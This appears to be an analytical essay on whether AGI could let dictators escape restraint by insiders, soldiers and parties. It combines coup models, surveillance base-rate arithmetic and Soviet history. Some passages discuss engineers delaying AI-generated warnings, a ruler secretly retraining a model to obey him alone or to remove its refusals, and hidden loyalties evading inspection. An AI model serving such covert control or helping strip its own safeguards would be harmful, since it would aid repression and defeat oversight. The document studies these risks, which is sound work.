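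Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that people censor themselves when they believe the state sees everything. They call this the panopticon bluff, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison where one guard could be watching any inmate at any moment. The bluff can stop working once people see the system fail. In Henan province in 2022, local officials reportedly turned bank depositors' covid health codes red to stop them from travelling to a protest, which made the codes look like a political tool.

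Both accounts may be right if deterrence works for years and then fails within days. A ruler would then be unwise to dismiss his police when the streets were quiet, since he might need them all back at short notice. He could safely do without them only if the AGI and its robots could keep control even after deterrence failed.

### Screening a country and screening a leadership

Anastasopoulos and Lian mainly argue that a regime faces what they call the autocrat's calibration dilemma. Any system that predicts who is dangerous needs a threshold, a level of suspicion above which it flags a person. A low threshold flags many innocent people, which creates grievances and swamps the security services with false leads, while a high one misses real opponents. They argue that a regime can choose which kind of error to make but can't avoid both.

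The problem is worst when real threats are rare. In one of their examples, a system that is 99 per cent accurate scans a million people, of whom ten are threats. If it misjudges 1 per cent of the innocent and 1 per cent of the guilty, the chance that a flagged person really is a threat is

(0.99 × threats) / (0.99 × threats + 0.01 × innocent people)

The table applies the same formula to 200 insiders of whom ten are plotting.

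| | The population | The insiders |
|---|---|---|
| People screened | 1,000,000 | 200 |
| Real threats | 10 | 10 |
| Real threats flagged | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Innocent people flagged | about 10,000 | 1.9 |
| Chance that a flagged person is a threat | 0.1% | 84% |

The police would have to investigate about a thousand people to find each real opponent in the population. The ruler, with a list of about 12 insiders, could dismiss them all. False positives are therefore a strong objection to mass prediction but a much weaker one to the surveillance of elites. Anastasopoulos and Lian themselves say that AI is good at confirming the identity of someone the state already suspects, and a nervous ruler may suspect all 200 insiders.

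The insider figures are optimistic from the ruler's point of view, however. If only one of the 200 were plotting, the system would flag about two innocent people along with the plotter, so about a third of its suspects would be guilty. It might also be less than 99 per cent accurate, because there are few past plots to learn from and insiders usually know how the state watches people. Mistakes would also be more dangerous, since a loyal general who learned that he was on the list would have a good reason to start plotting.

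### What would better AI change?

Better AI could reduce the problem by lowering the rate of false alarms. Anastasopoulos and Lian predict that it will not solve the problem, because no amount of processing power can change the arithmetic of rare events, but the result of that arithmetic depends on the false alarm rate. For the list of suspects from the whole population to be as reliable as the list of insiders, that rate would have to fall from one in 100 to about one in 500,000. This is a huge improvement, but an AGI might come close to it by investigating each suspect further.

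Human analysts now have to check the alerts, which Anastasopoulos and Lian identify as a bottleneck. Copies of an AGI could instead open 10,000 investigations at once. If each new check used fresh evidence and was also 99 per cent accurate, a second check would cut the number of innocent suspects from 10,000 to 100, and a third would cut it to one. The system would still catch nearly all of the ten real threats.

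This works only if the checks make different mistakes. Otherwise, they might all flag a novelist researching a book about a coup, and they would all miss people who had learned to hide. Anastasopoulos and Lian stress that citizens adapt by using coded language, leaving their phones at home or meeting in person. An AGI could probably learn a new code faster than today's systems do, but it could not hear a conversation in a field with no microphone. Their last reason is that officials distort the data they report, which a more capable system would not automatically correct.

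Some uncertainty would remain even with perfect surveillance, because many of the people who will join a protest next month have not decided to yet, so they have no intention that the AGI could detect. Insiders who plot against the ruler usually have to approach one another first, which would give the AGI something to detect. But an officer who changes sides on the day because he sees others doing so may leave no earlier trace.

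People outside the government would have AI too. *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026), from the Carnegie Endowment, argues that AI helps activists organise and hold governments accountable, but also helps governments repress them. In Truex's *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships*, Molly Roberts similarly compares AI to social media, which people used both to organise and to repress. Amodei argues, however, that a population without comparably powerful AI could not defend itself. His argument would be strongest if the state held the only AGI, and weaker if citizens could run a model only a few months behind it.

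The objection that a ruler would still need human enforcers depends more than the others on whether robots could replace them. Without such robots, an AGI could still help a ruler by monitoring the people he can't replace. According to Gunitsky, a Chinese system called Zero Trust compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments began rolling it back in 2019 under pressure from the officials it monitored.

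In *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?* (2026), Maria Nagawa explains that civil servants can resist abuses because politicians cannot perfectly observe what civil servants want or do, and argues that AI is closing this gap. The officials in the Zero Trust case resisted successfully even though the system could monitor them, presumably because the state still needed them to do their jobs. If an AGI could both detect disobedience and do the work of those who disobeyed, officials would lose that protection as well.

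The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), by Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, argues that AGI does not promise a bureaucracy that runs entirely without people. One reason to agree is that a government has to settle disputes about its goals, so a ministry where AI does all the clerical work may still need people to decide whose claim comes first. It could need very few, however, and a ruler with no colleagues to consult could decide everything himself.

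### The guards who would remain

An AGI would also need custodians to run, secure and retrain it, and they might have more power over the ruler than his soldiers ever had. Gunitsky and the security expert Bruce Schneier call such people digital praetorians, after the Roman guard that protected the empire's rulers and later auctioned the throne. Their work is too technical for a ruler to judge. Instead of depending on many unreliable people, he would depend on a much smaller and less transparent group.

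An AGI's custodians could harm the ruler without attacking anyone. When the mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin marched on Moscow in 2023, Vladimir Putin relied on his security services to tell him what was happening. Gunitsky and Schneier suggest that a future ruler may get warnings of a revolt from machines instead, and that engineers who had made a deal with the challenger could delay those warnings by a few hours.

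A guard strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to remove him, a problem political scientists call the guardianship dilemma. The ruler seems to have to choose between danger from his guards and danger from everyone else. McMahon and Slantchev think this reasoning is incomplete, because a general who takes power also inherits the threats the ruler faced.

Their model shows how this can keep a general loyal. He has military resources *m*, and the ruler's own defences have a strength of 1. An outside threat, which may be a foreign army or a rebellion, has a strength of *T*. If the general is as competent as the ruler, his chance of winning a coup is *m*/(*m* + 1), and his chance of then defeating the threat is *m*/(*m* + *T*). Ruling is worth 1 to him, his present position is worth *b*, defeat is worth nothing, and attempting a coup costs him *c*. He stays loyal if

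*b* × *m*/(*m* + *T*) ≥ *m*/(*m* + 1) × *m*/(*m* + *T*) − *c*

The table gives three illustrative cases in which *b* is 0.3 and *c* is 0.1. The last case extends the model by replacing the general with a custodian who could take full command of the AGI.

| Guard | Resources (*m*) | Threat (*T*) | Value of loyalty | Value of a coup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, weak threat | 4 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.54 |
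| General, grave threat | 4 | 20 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Custodian, grave threat | 99 | 20 | 0.25 | 0.72 |

The general would rebel when the threat was weak but not when it was grave, because he would probably lose to a grave threat after taking power. The custodian would rebel even under the grave threat, because the AGI would probably defeat it for him. To keep the custodian loyal, the ruler would have to raise the value of his position to about 0.87, nearly as good as ruling, compared with only 0.2 for the general. An AGI that made the regime safe from its enemies could therefore bring back the dilemma that McMahon and Slantchev found overstated for armies.

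In the model, the ruler can also limit a guard's resources. With an AGI, he might divide the work so that no team could run the system alone, but any team could then stop it. Giving each team a complete copy would prevent such stoppages, but any team could then use its copy against him. Keeping some human soldiers as well would reduce both risks.

The ruler would also have to know how serious the threats were. McMahon and Slantchev find that the guardianship dilemma is hardest to manage when the guards know more about the threat than the ruler does. If he underestimates it, he leaves his forces too weak to meet it, and if he overestimates it, he may make them strong enough to overthrow him. This problem would be especially severe for a ruler who got all his warnings through the AGI, because its custodians could know more than he did about both the threats and the system. A separate intelligence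 service staffed by people would help, but he would then depend on that service too.

McMahon and Slantchev argue that a ruler does better to appoint competent officers and give them fewer resources, since incompetent ones waste what they get. This challenges the common view that dictators prefer loyal but incompetent officers to able ones who might betray them. For an AGI, their approach would mean hiring the best engineers and restricting what each could access. But the ruler might need one of those engineers to tell him whether the restrictions worked.

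Some governments already treat technical workers as hard to replace. When IT specialists began to leave Russia after February 2022, the government gave tech workers deferments from conscription, exempted their firms from taxes and subsidised their mortgages. Gunitsky thinks a regime has to keep the whole pool of talent because it can't know in advance which engineers it will need. But Russia also needed these workers for its economy, so these concessions are only modest evidence of what they could demand as custodians of an AGI.

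A ruler could try hiring foreign engineers to run the AGI, as rulers have long hired foreign bodyguards. In 2011 Abu Dhabi's crown prince paid the company of Erik Prince, an American security contractor, half a billion dollars for a foreign battalion to put down internal revolts. Foreign engineers would probably have few ties to the ruler's domestic rivals, but they might answer to their own government.

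A ruler who depended on an American-run AI service to police his capital could lose access to it because of a decision in Washington. Two American companies, OpenAI and Oracle, will operate the giant data centre planned for Abu Dhabi. In June 2026 an American export-control order barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, and Anthropic shut the models off for every customer until the government lifted the controls on 30 June.

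An AGI that could maintain and retrain itself would eventually remove the need for human custodians. The ruler would then have no engineers to fear, but also nobody who could repair the AGI or tell him if it stopped doing what he intended. Gunitsky does not expect human custodians to become unnecessary in the foreseeable future, though he mentions a prominent AI researcher who believes AI systems will soon be fully autonomous.

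### Could trained-in refusals replace a soldier's conscience?

Developers can train a model to refuse some orders, so an AGI might in principle decline to fire on a crowd. Forethought does not expect AI systems to be slavishly loyal to leaders by default. It expects pressure to make them follow the law, established rules and ethical norms, especially in governments and armies, where scrutiny will be high. It recommends rules that forbid AI systems to help with coups, and independent tests of whether they comply.

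These rules could fail even in a democracy. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army hurries to deploy robots during a crisis, and the head of state insists that they obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both him and the law without settling which takes priority, so the robots carry out some illegal orders. An autocrat might avoid the conflict between his orders and the law by changing the law first.

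A soldier's conscience comes largely from his family, religion or home town. A ruler can select and indoctrinate soldiers, but he can't rewrite what they learned as children. With an AGI, however, whoever controls its training can try to change the values that might make it refuse an order. If the ruler controls that training, a refusal will probably last only until he learns of it and can have the AGI retrained. The refusal might still save lives in the meantime, since retraining takes time and can go wrong.

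Soldiers also differ from one another. Suppose an order needs 100 soldiers and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of refusing. The chance that all obey is 0.98 to the power of 100, or about 13 per cent. If 100 robots run the same model, with the same 2 per cent chance of refusing, they will probably all make the same choice, so the chance that all obey is closer to 98 per cent. One soldier's refusal rarely stops an operation, but it can show others that refusing is possible. If the robots did refuse, however, the ruler might lose his whole force at once.

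Refusals trained into an AGI would be more durable if the ruler could not order its retraining alone. A politburo or a group of generals might agree that the AGI must not act against any member without the whole group's approval. Under one-man rule, there might be nobody in a position to ask for such a limit. The members of a ruling group would need their own experts to check that nobody had secretly changed the system, and those experts could miss a hidden loyalty. The agreement would not protect the public unless the members chose to extend it.

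The specialists who would have to retrain the AGI to remove its objection to shooting civilians could also refuse. Some might resign, delay or deliberately do the work badly. But they would be far fewer than the soldiers in an army, and they would be working far from the people the robots might shoot. The ruler could also try to replace them with AI, since Forethought expects AI systems to take over much of the work of building their successors.

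## How do insiders restrain a ruler, and would AGI weaken them?

Until an AGI can do all the work of running and defending a state, a ruler will have colleagues who can remove him. They may command troops, run the secret police or lead a provincial party machine. *The Politics of Dictatorship* (Frantz and Ezrow, 2011) notes that members of a dictator's inner circle oust him far more often than opposition groups do. Insiders who could still threaten to oust him might be able to restrain his use of an AGI, but the AGI might also weaken their threat.

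### Agreements that no court can enforce

When a general secretary and his politburo agree to share jobs and revenue, no court can enforce the agreement. The political scientist Milan Svolik builds his theory of autocracy on this problem. In *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes*, he argues that a ruler can exploit his position to gain power at his colleagues' expense, and that they may try to deter him by threatening a coup.

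*The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government* (Boix and Svolik, 2009) sets out the balance of power in a formal model. If staying in office takes 60 per cent of all the power in a country, counting troops, money and followers, a ruler who has 35 per cent must find allies with another 25. The other powerful people in the country, including his allies, have 65 per cent between them, so they could govern without him, which makes the allies' threat to remove him credible.

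If an AGI raised the ruler's own share to 45 per cent, the others would have only 55 and could no longer replace him. He would still need some of them until his share reached 60. On these figures, insiders would lose the ability to replace the ruler well before the AGI let him rule without them.

The ruler also knows better than his allies how much there is to share. In the model, some years are good and others leave nothing, so a ruler can pretend that a good year was a bad one and keep everything. Allies who suspect this may rebel against a ruler who is telling the truth. Boix and Svolik argue that politburos, ruling councils and legislatures make such mistakes less likely. Members who meet regularly learn more about the government's affairs, and they can see when the ruler breaks the rules on who takes part and how they decide. If he cancels a meeting or appoints someone without a vote,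 they can notice while they still have time to act.

An AGI would give the ruler more to lie about. He might falsely tell the politburo that the system was a year away from being useful, or that it watched only foreign embassies. Members would not discover the lie at their weekly meetings unless some of them could read the logs or test the system themselves.

A council can't restrain a ruler whom its members can't threaten. Boix and Svolik predict that rulers will abandon such institutions when power shifts markedly in their favour. They tested this on legislatures, using export concentration and the end of the Cold War as rough indicators of the balance of power. Both indicators were related to the existence of legislatures as Boix and Svolik predicted. The export result may apply to AGI, since a system that produced much of the state's income might strengthen a ruler as a single dominant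 export does.

### How much must the ruler leave to his insiders?

Suppose insiders expect to get 5 a year if a rebellion succeeds and nothing if it fails. They will stay loyal if

what the ruler leaves them each year ≥ chance of success × 5

If a rebellion has a 0.7 chance of success, the ruler must leave insiders 3.5. If an AGI helps him find plots early and cuts the chance to 0.3, he only has to leave them 1.5. The insiders would lose more than half their share even if they all kept their posts and titles. Their share could include money or a say in policy, such as a rule that the AGI may not read their messages.

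These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured how far an AGI would reduce the chance of a successful coup. It plausibly would reduce that chance, because surveillance raises far fewer false alarms among a few hundred insiders than among millions of citizens. Punishment would strengthen the effect. If failed rebels also lost 2 each year, the ruler would have to leave insiders 2.9 without the AGI and only 0.1 with it. But the AGI might also make office more valuable, because successful rebels would inherit it. If they could then expect 10 a year, a 0.3 chance of success would be worth 3 before counting punishment, nearly as much as a coup attempt was worth without the AGI.

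The inequality treats the insiders as if they were one person. Boix and Svolik consider a single insider who must choose without knowing what the others will do. If he stays loyal and the rebellion succeeds anyway, he loses his place, so loyalty pays only if the rebellion fails. The condition becomes

chance of failure × what the ruler leaves him ≥ chance of success × 5

The ruler must now offer him 11.7 when the chance of success is 0.7, and 2.1 when it is 0.3. Few rulers could offer 11.7, so an AGI might stabilise some autocracies that would otherwise collapse.

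In the model, an insider who is exactly undecided about joining a rebellion has no idea whether the others are keener than he is, so he treats every level of support as equally likely. He therefore puts the chance of success at 0.7 if the rebellion needs 30 per cent of insiders to join, and at 0.3 if it needs 70 per cent. An AGI could weaken insiders even without reading their messages, if a robot guard forced plotters to recruit more commanders.

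A ruler whose colleagues are already weak would gain much less. If their chance of success is 0.1, he leaves them only 0.5, and halving that chance lets him keep another 0.25. On this reasoning, an AGI that watches insiders would help a ruler most, and hurt his colleagues most, where those colleagues are strong.

### From contested to established rule

Svolik calls an autocracy contested while insiders can still credibly threaten to remove the ruler, and established once he has gathered so much power that they can't. A ruler can move from the first to the second in small steps, such as putting a friend in charge of the capital's garrison and then moving promotions into his own office. His colleagues may not be sure whether each change is a grab for power or ordinary administration, and it is very risky to rebel to find out.

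Suppose each step the insiders let pass lowers their chance of a successful rebellion by 0.1. After the first, a rebellion is worth 3.0 to them instead of 3.5, so the ruler can cut their share to 3.0 and they still have no reason to rebel. After five steps, their chance is 0.2 and he has to leave them only 1.0. They would have rebelled if he had tried to cut their share to 1.0 at the start, but they accept each smaller cut because their chance of success has already fallen by the time he makes it.

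A ruler could take many such steps to control an AGI. The ruler's office might open a second account for giving instructions, replace the official who keeps the logs, or describe a retraining run as a security update. A rule against retraining the system without the politburo's written consent would make a breach easier to recognise, but only if someone independent of the ruler was watching.

### How often do rulers lose office?

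Geddes and colleagues calculated how often leaders lost office and how often whole regimes ended, leaving out leaders who died naturally or fell to foreign invasions.

| Type | Leaders ousted per year | Regimes ending per year |
|---|---|---|
| Military | about 16–20% | about 13% |
| Dominant-party | a little more than in monarchies | well below the rate for leaders |
| Monarchy | about 5% | about 2% |
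| Personalist | similar to the rate for regimes | similar to the rate for leaders |

If these rates stayed constant, a leader with an 18 per cent risk each year would have about a 14 per cent chance of lasting ten years, while one with a 5 per cent risk would have a 60 per cent chance. The true rates are somewhat higher, because Geddes and colleagues counted only leaders in office on 1 January and so missed those who gained and lost power within the same year.

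Frantz and Ezrow attribute the high rate in juntas to two advantages. Officers belong to an organisation that helps them act together, and they command troops. Members of a politburo have an organisation but usually no troops of their own. The people around a personalist ruler often lack both, and they compete with one another for his favour.

Many of the ousters in military regimes also ended the regime, so the figures don't quite show that juntas restrain their leaders best. Subtracting the rate at which regimes fell from the rate at which leaders fell gives a rough estimate of how often a leader fell and the regime survived. The estimate is 3 to 7 per cent a year in military regimes and about 3 per cent in monarchies, a much smaller gap than in the rates for leaders alone. It is imprecise because a regime can also end through a change of rules while its leader stays. In personalist regimes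 the result is close to zero, which suggests that insiders there can seldom remove the ruler without risking the whole regime.

These data also don't record successful restraint, because a general secretary who drops a plan when the politburo objects stays in office, as does one whom nobody dares to contradict. Term limits are another complication, because they can restrain a ruler even if his colleagues never plot against him. Geddes and colleagues report separate figures that exclude leaders who step down because of a term limit.

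Removing a ruler is also usually a drastic step. Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik (2016) cite Svolik's finding that about two-thirds of leadership changes in dictatorships between 1946 and 2008 broke official rules or established conventions. Almost half involved the military, and about a third involved open violence. Insiders might risk a coup to stop a ruler from using an AGI to purge them all, but probably not to stop him from using it to read one colleague's messages.

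Insiders may remove a ruler for ignoring them, but also for being too conciliatory. Frantz and Ezrow recount that Nigerian officers overthrew Yakubu Gowon in 1975 partly because he had stopped consulting the Supreme Military Council, which is the kind of restraint Svolik describes. But Argentina's junta removed Roberto Viola in 1981 because he had opened talks with union leaders and brought civilians into the cabinet. Officers like Argentina's might remove a ruler for refusing to use an AGI against unions.

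### How rulers escape their colleagues

According to Frantz and Ezrow, the struggle over whether a regime becomes personalist usually happens when a group seizes power or in the first few years afterwards. The new ruler tries to gather power, and the rest of the group usually stops him if they belong to a disciplined party or a professional army, but fail if their organisation is weak. Rulers keep trying later, but established institutions are hard to change. In East Germany, Walter Ulbricht tried to increase his power through purges and expulsions, but opposition within his party limited his success.

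*Power Concentration*, a chapter of *How Dictatorships Work* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2018), examines how factions among insiders affect their struggle with the ruler. Insiders all want the regime to survive, but they compete with one another for power and resources. They can bargain with the ruler as one body when united, but divisions let him win over some members and exclude others. Even an organisation that looks strong may offer them little protection. The chapter opens with Islam Karimov, the last Communist Party leader of Soviet Uzbekistan, who eliminated the republic's Communist Party before formal independence and stayed on as dictator.

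Factions cause a further problem when the insiders have weapons. In the 1960s, Benin's small army was divided by region, rank and training. Its military rulers tried hard to share power, and one government brought captains, lieutenants and non-commissioned officers into the leadership, but other officers kept overthrowing them. Geddes and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty was that insiders couldn't make reliable promises to the ruler, rather than that he couldn't make them to insiders. A general could promise his own support, but he couldn't stop a major from staging a coup. The ruler had little reason to share power because doing so didn't make him safe.

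Mathieu Kérékou, who took power in Benin in 1972, survived several coup attempts in his first two years. In 1974 he began building a party, with six close friends in its politburo. Its civilian supporters helped him remove the most threatening officers from posts where they could have launched a coup, and he ruled until 1990. Geddes and colleagues find that rulers generally face fewer coups after creating a party, and that regimes that create one after taking power last longer than otherwise similar regimes without a party.

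Like a party, an AGI might give a ruler support that didn't come from his officers. But a party can also bring out a crowd. When two senior officers in Paraguay criticised a treaty that the dictator Alfredo Stroessner had signed, his party organised a demonstration in the capital, and letters of support filled the newspapers. After a failed coup in Guatemala, an officer said the commander had held back because civilians were standing in front of the tanks. An AGI could write the letters and plan the demonstration, but people would still have to attend.

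Surveillance could also strengthen senior insiders if they, and not the ruler, received the reports. Generals who used an AGI to watch their own junior officers could prevent more unauthorised coups. The ruler could then rely more on the generals' promises of support, and would have a better reason to share power with them. Such monitoring might well be the most useful thing an AGI could do for a divided army.

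The evidence in *How Dictatorships Work* comes from regimes that existed before 2011. Al Majalla's *Paths to Power*, a review of the book, points out that its data end just as democratic erosion began to speed up, so they offer little evidence about leaders who gather power gradually after winning elections. An AGI might also give a ruler a new chance to gather power long after his first few years in office, when his colleagues think they have settled how to share it.

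### Allies from a new industry

A ruler could also gain power over his colleagues through the people who build and sell AI. Kaire (2026), in *Strong economies, strongman leaders*, argues that new sources of wealth or influence can let a leader bring in new allies and weaken the established elite. He thinks AI may become such a source. If it produces a new elite whose success depends on its relationship with the leader, the leader gains another base of support. Kaire's main example is China, where one of Xi Jinping's closest allies leads the commission that oversees science and technology.

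The owner of an AI company might depend on the ruler for chips, electricity, contracts and permission to operate. He would probably have no troops or provincial followers, so he would be less dangerous to the ruler than a general. Like Kérékou's six friends, he would owe his high position to the ruler. The ruler could then risk offending an old party family or a group of commanders whose support he had once needed.

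It is hard to say how long such allies would remain dependent on the ruler, and Kaire himself says that nobody yet knows how far the process will go. A company that earned most of its money abroad could survive losing a government contract. A company that ran the state's only AGI might become more dangerous to the ruler than the generals it had helped him ignore. To prevent that, he would have to keep several companies in competition or take the system away from its builders once it worked.

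Kaire argued in *Can't Coalesce, Can't Constrain* that insiders need cohesion to restrain a ruler. Newcomers could therefore weaken the old insiders by dividing them, even if the newcomers were disloyal to the ruler. A politburo of party veterans and AI executives might find it harder to agree on a response to the ruler than one made up only of veterans.

Kaire's research on economic reform suggests that the public could suffer even where the old insiders stayed strong. In his book *The Road to Repression*, he examines why human rights abuses increased in about half of all autocracies after they opened their economies. He argues that reform threatened established insiders by enriching outsiders, and that leaders who needed the insiders' support reassured them by cracking down on the opposition. Mexico's presidents, for example, repressed an opposition they had long tolerated. A ruler building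 an AI industry might face the same complaints from his generals or party bosses, and the AGI would make a crackdown easier.

### Would insiders act before the AGI was finished?

Insiders who foresaw this would have a strong reason to rebel before the AGI was ready. Suppose it will be ready next year. If they stay loyal, they get 3.5 this year and 1.5 next year, or 5 in total. If they rebel now, they have a 0.7 chance of getting 5 in both years, which is worth 7, so they should rebel. Without the AGI, 3.5 a year would have been enough to keep them loyal. If the AGI also raised the value of a successful rebellion to 10 next year, the gap would widen, with rebelling now worth 10.5 and staying loyal worth 6.5.

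The ruler could try to make up the difference with a large payment now. Magaloni (2008), in *Credible Power-Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule*, explains why this may fail. In her model, a rival with a good enough chance of overthrowing the ruler rebels even if he has been paid, since he keeps the money either way. A rival too weak to rebel gets nothing, because the ruler doesn't need to pay him. An insider who understands this will want to keep his means of rebellion and will distrust any offer that requires giving them up first.

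A coup before the AGI was ready would still be difficult. The plotters would have to know roughly when it would be ready, and the ruler would try to hide the date. Each plotter might hope that someone else would take the risk. Insiders who expected to help run the AGI might side with the ruler. A failed attempt would also show him whom to purge. He might even guess that his colleagues were considering a coup and arrest them first, so the approach of an AGI could be dangerous even if nobody had yet misused it.

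If insiders did wait, the ruler would not necessarily be safe from them. PoliSciData's *Personalized Autocracies Force Elites Into Deadlier Tactics* summarises research finding that insiders change their methods as a ruler gathers power. At first they replace him through a coup that keeps the regime. Later they turn to coups that change the regime as well, and when his personal power is at its height, even these become too risky and they resort to assassination. An AGI that detected conspiracies might push them further towards assassination, because a bodyguard acting alone need not send messages that it could detect.

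### What would make a bargain credible?

Insiders might prefer to demand shared control of the AGI before it was finished, while they could still credibly threaten to remove the ruler. His promise to keep leaving them 3.5 would not protect them by itself, because once their chance of removing him fell to 0.3, he could safely cut their share to 1.5. The agreement would have to keep that chance near 0.7 by protecting their ability to remove him.

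In Magaloni's account, a ruler can solve his problem by letting a party control access to government posts. Its members can then expect future rewards, provided the party really controls the posts and seems likely to last. The equivalent for an AGI would be a body that appointed the custodians and had to consent before the ruler could dismiss them. Meng argues in *Accessing the State* that institutions constrain a leader only when they give other elites access to the state, which strengthens potential challengers and limits his discretion. By that standard, a seat on an AI advisory council would offer little protection, while a defence minister would have much more if his own troops guarded the data centre and his staff kept a copy of the logs.

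Military rulers have made their promises credible by giving up some of their powers. Geddes and colleagues mention rulers who retire from active duty and so give up control of promotions and commands. A ruler can also leave the internal security services under the military chain of command, which makes it harder for him to spy on other officers or kill them. An AGI used for surveillance could also stay under the military chain of command, with no separate line to the ruler's office.

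The ruler would need assurances too, because colleagues who shared control of the AGI could use it to overthrow him. One compromise would be to let them stop the system but not give it orders on their own. They could then block a purge without being able to direct the AGI against him. But if the ruler depended on the AGI for protection, they might be able to bring him down by switching it off at the right moment, so he would probably resist giving anyone that power.

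The ruler could also cheat by having his staff run a copy of the model somewhere else, retrained to obey him alone. Even if insiders guarded the original data centre perfectly, its logs would not reveal the copy, so insiders would also have to track the country's advanced chips. This would be easier in a country that imported a few thousand than in one that made its own.

Frantz and Ezrow criticise Magaloni for assuming that rulers create their institutions from scratch, when most inherit a party, an army or a looser organisation. Her assumption may suit control of an AGI better than most other questions of power, because few existing party statutes or army regulations can settle who may retrain such a system. Inherited organisations would still affect who wrote the new rules. A politburo or a general staff already has meetings, staff and procedures that its members can use to make demands.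 Insiders whom a personalist ruler had chosen one by one and set against each other would first have to find out which of the others they could trust.

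## Would a ruling party restrain the use of AGI?

A general secretary who wanted personal control of an AGI would have to overcome a party organisation that predates his leadership. The party's senior members meet regularly, know which committee is responsible for what, and may hope to outlast him. They could restrain him if the party actually controlled careers, meetings, the succession, and the army and police.

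### What gives a party power over its leader?

In ordinary times, a ruling party probably restrains people most through its control of their careers. If party committees decide who becomes a governor or a general, ambitious people have to please those committees, and so would an engineer who ran the state's AGI. But the leader also has a large say in appointments. Robert Daniels, a historian of the Soviet Union, described a "circular flow of power", in which a leader promotes allies who then support him in the bodies that choose the leader. Control of careers therefore restrains a new leader much more than one who has been filling posts for ten years.

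Boix and Svolik argue that regular meetings help party members notice what the leader is doing. Succession rules, such as a two-term limit, give rivals a reason to wait their turn instead of plotting. Communist parties also put party committees and political officers inside the army and police to keep those forces loyal to the party as a whole. This makes it hard for generals to act alone, but it doesn't settle whom they should obey when the party's leaders disagree.

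*Prestige, Manipulation, and Coercion* (Torigian 2022), a history of the power struggles after the deaths of Stalin and Mao, argues that such rules were weak even in the Soviet Union and China. By Torigian's definition, strong institutions need clear rules and an impartial outsider to enforce them, and the two parties had neither. The winners relied on personal prestige, damaging information about their rivals and the support of soldiers or police, and they manoeuvred to have a friendly committee decide. The rules still had some effect. Winners tried hard to look lawful, losers accepted defeat rather than split the party, and no general overthrew a united civilian leadership.

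### Stalin, Beria and the bomb

Stalin escaped all of these restraints. In October 1952 he attacked two of his oldest colleagues, Vyacheslav Molotov and Anastas Mikoyan, in a speech to the Central Committee, the body of senior officials that formally outranked the party's top leaders. He replaced the Politburo with a 25-member Presidium, and the other leaders did not know how he had drawn up the list. Torigian writes that historians agree he meant to eliminate the older men. But as Stalin lay dying the following March, they regained their places in the top leadership and removed the younger newcomers, without holding the party congress that the rules required.

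The party regained its power because Stalin died. An AGI trained to obey him alone would have complicated the handover, because his heirs would have had to retrain it or switch it off, and the first to retrain it could have used it against the others.

Stalin's other heirs most feared Lavrenty Beria, who ran the political police. Nikita Khrushchev later explained that they couldn't vote him out, because he could have ordered his guards to arrest them as soon as anyone raised the subject. Instead, on 26 June 1953, Marshal Georgy Zhukov and other military officers waited near the Presidium's meeting, came in on a signal and seized him. Thirty armed officers replaced the Kremlin guards outside the building where Beria was being held, and two tank divisions took up positions in the capital.

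Party rules entitled Beria to defend himself before the Central Committee, but his colleagues refused to let him. They replaced the chief prosecutor and set up an eight-man court in which only two members had any connection with the justice system. The Presidium removed a dangerous man, but it needed the army's help and broke the party's own rules. Some of its members may not have known about the arrest beforehand.

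Beria also ran the Soviet nuclear programme, which is perhaps the closest parallel in the party's history to control of an AGI. The physicist Andrei Sakharov recalled that Georgy Malenkov, the head of government, knew nothing about the work on thermonuclear weapons until after Beria's arrest. A former nuclear specialist said Beria had made decisions about heavy water and rocket tests without telling the Central Committee or the government. Some leaders seem to have worried that he would threaten to use the atomic bomb in a coup, though Torigian finds no reliable evidence that he was planning one.

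Beria's colleagues met him regularly throughout, yet he kept them ignorant of a programme that needed reactors and test sites. A custodian could therefore probably hide the retraining of an AGI, which needs only computers and a few specialists.

The leaders also had reason to fear surveillance. Zhukov told the Central Committee in 1957 that Malenkov's private safe had contained 58 volumes of conversations among the country's marshals. Malenkov denied any part in the eavesdropping and said he had been a target himself. An AGI could eavesdrop on every senior official and summarize their conversations the same day. After Beria's arrest, the leaders quickly stopped the eavesdropping on several marshals and cut the police ministry's staff. In 1954 they made the security police a committee, the KGB, hoping to keep it under closer party control.

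### Which committee would the AGI obey?

Khrushchev soon held that control himself. The KGB addressed its reports to the Central Committee, but they went first to him, as the party's first secretary. When Nikolai Bulganin, by then head of government, complained that he was missing information, the KGB's chief, Ivan Serov, replied that he was following a formal decision of the Presidium. A party that shared control of an AGI could lose its ability to inspect the system in the same way, through an office rule about who receives the logs first.

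In June 1957 seven of the eleven full members of the Presidium tried to remove Khrushchev, whom they accused of ignoring collective leadership. They also demanded that the KGB answer to the whole Presidium and that a special committee monitor the agency's work. If the Presidium had had the final say, Khrushchev would have lost his post.

Zhukov, now defence minister, and Serov saved Khrushchev by insisting that the Central Committee decide. Military aircraft flew its members to Moscow, and another marshal and Serov led a group of them into the Presidium's meeting. Zhukov warned that the army would not support removing people from the leadership. Maksim Saburov, one of Khrushchev's opponents, later admitted saying that officers had come that day and tanks would come the next. The Central Committee backed Khrushchev and condemned his opponents.

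It was unclear which body had the right to decide. According to Serov's memoirs, Khrushchev himself said that the Presidium could dismiss the two men, who controlled the army and the KGB, but they replied that they would give up their posts only to the Central Committee. They had effectively chosen which body would decide.

An AGI's instructions might settle such a dispute in advance. An AGI set to obey a majority of the Presidium would have helped to remove Khrushchev, while one set to obey the Central Committee would have waited for the full meeting that saved him. If it took orders from the first secretary, he might have used it to discover the plot and stop his opponents before they met. Party statutes are often vague about who has the final say, and an engineer who had to turn them into working rules would be making a political choice, perhaps without realising it.

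Khrushchev's side also used secrets to win. Zhukov read out documents from Stalin's purges and accused Molotov and Lazar Kaganovich of approving the execution of 38,679 people. Khrushchev had taken part in the purges too, but a former secret policeman said that Serov supplied the documents against Khrushchev's opponents and destroyed those that would have compromised Khrushchev. An AGI could search decades of files for every insider's crimes. In a party where most senior people had something to hide, whoever chose the AGI's targets would have a powerful hold over the rest.

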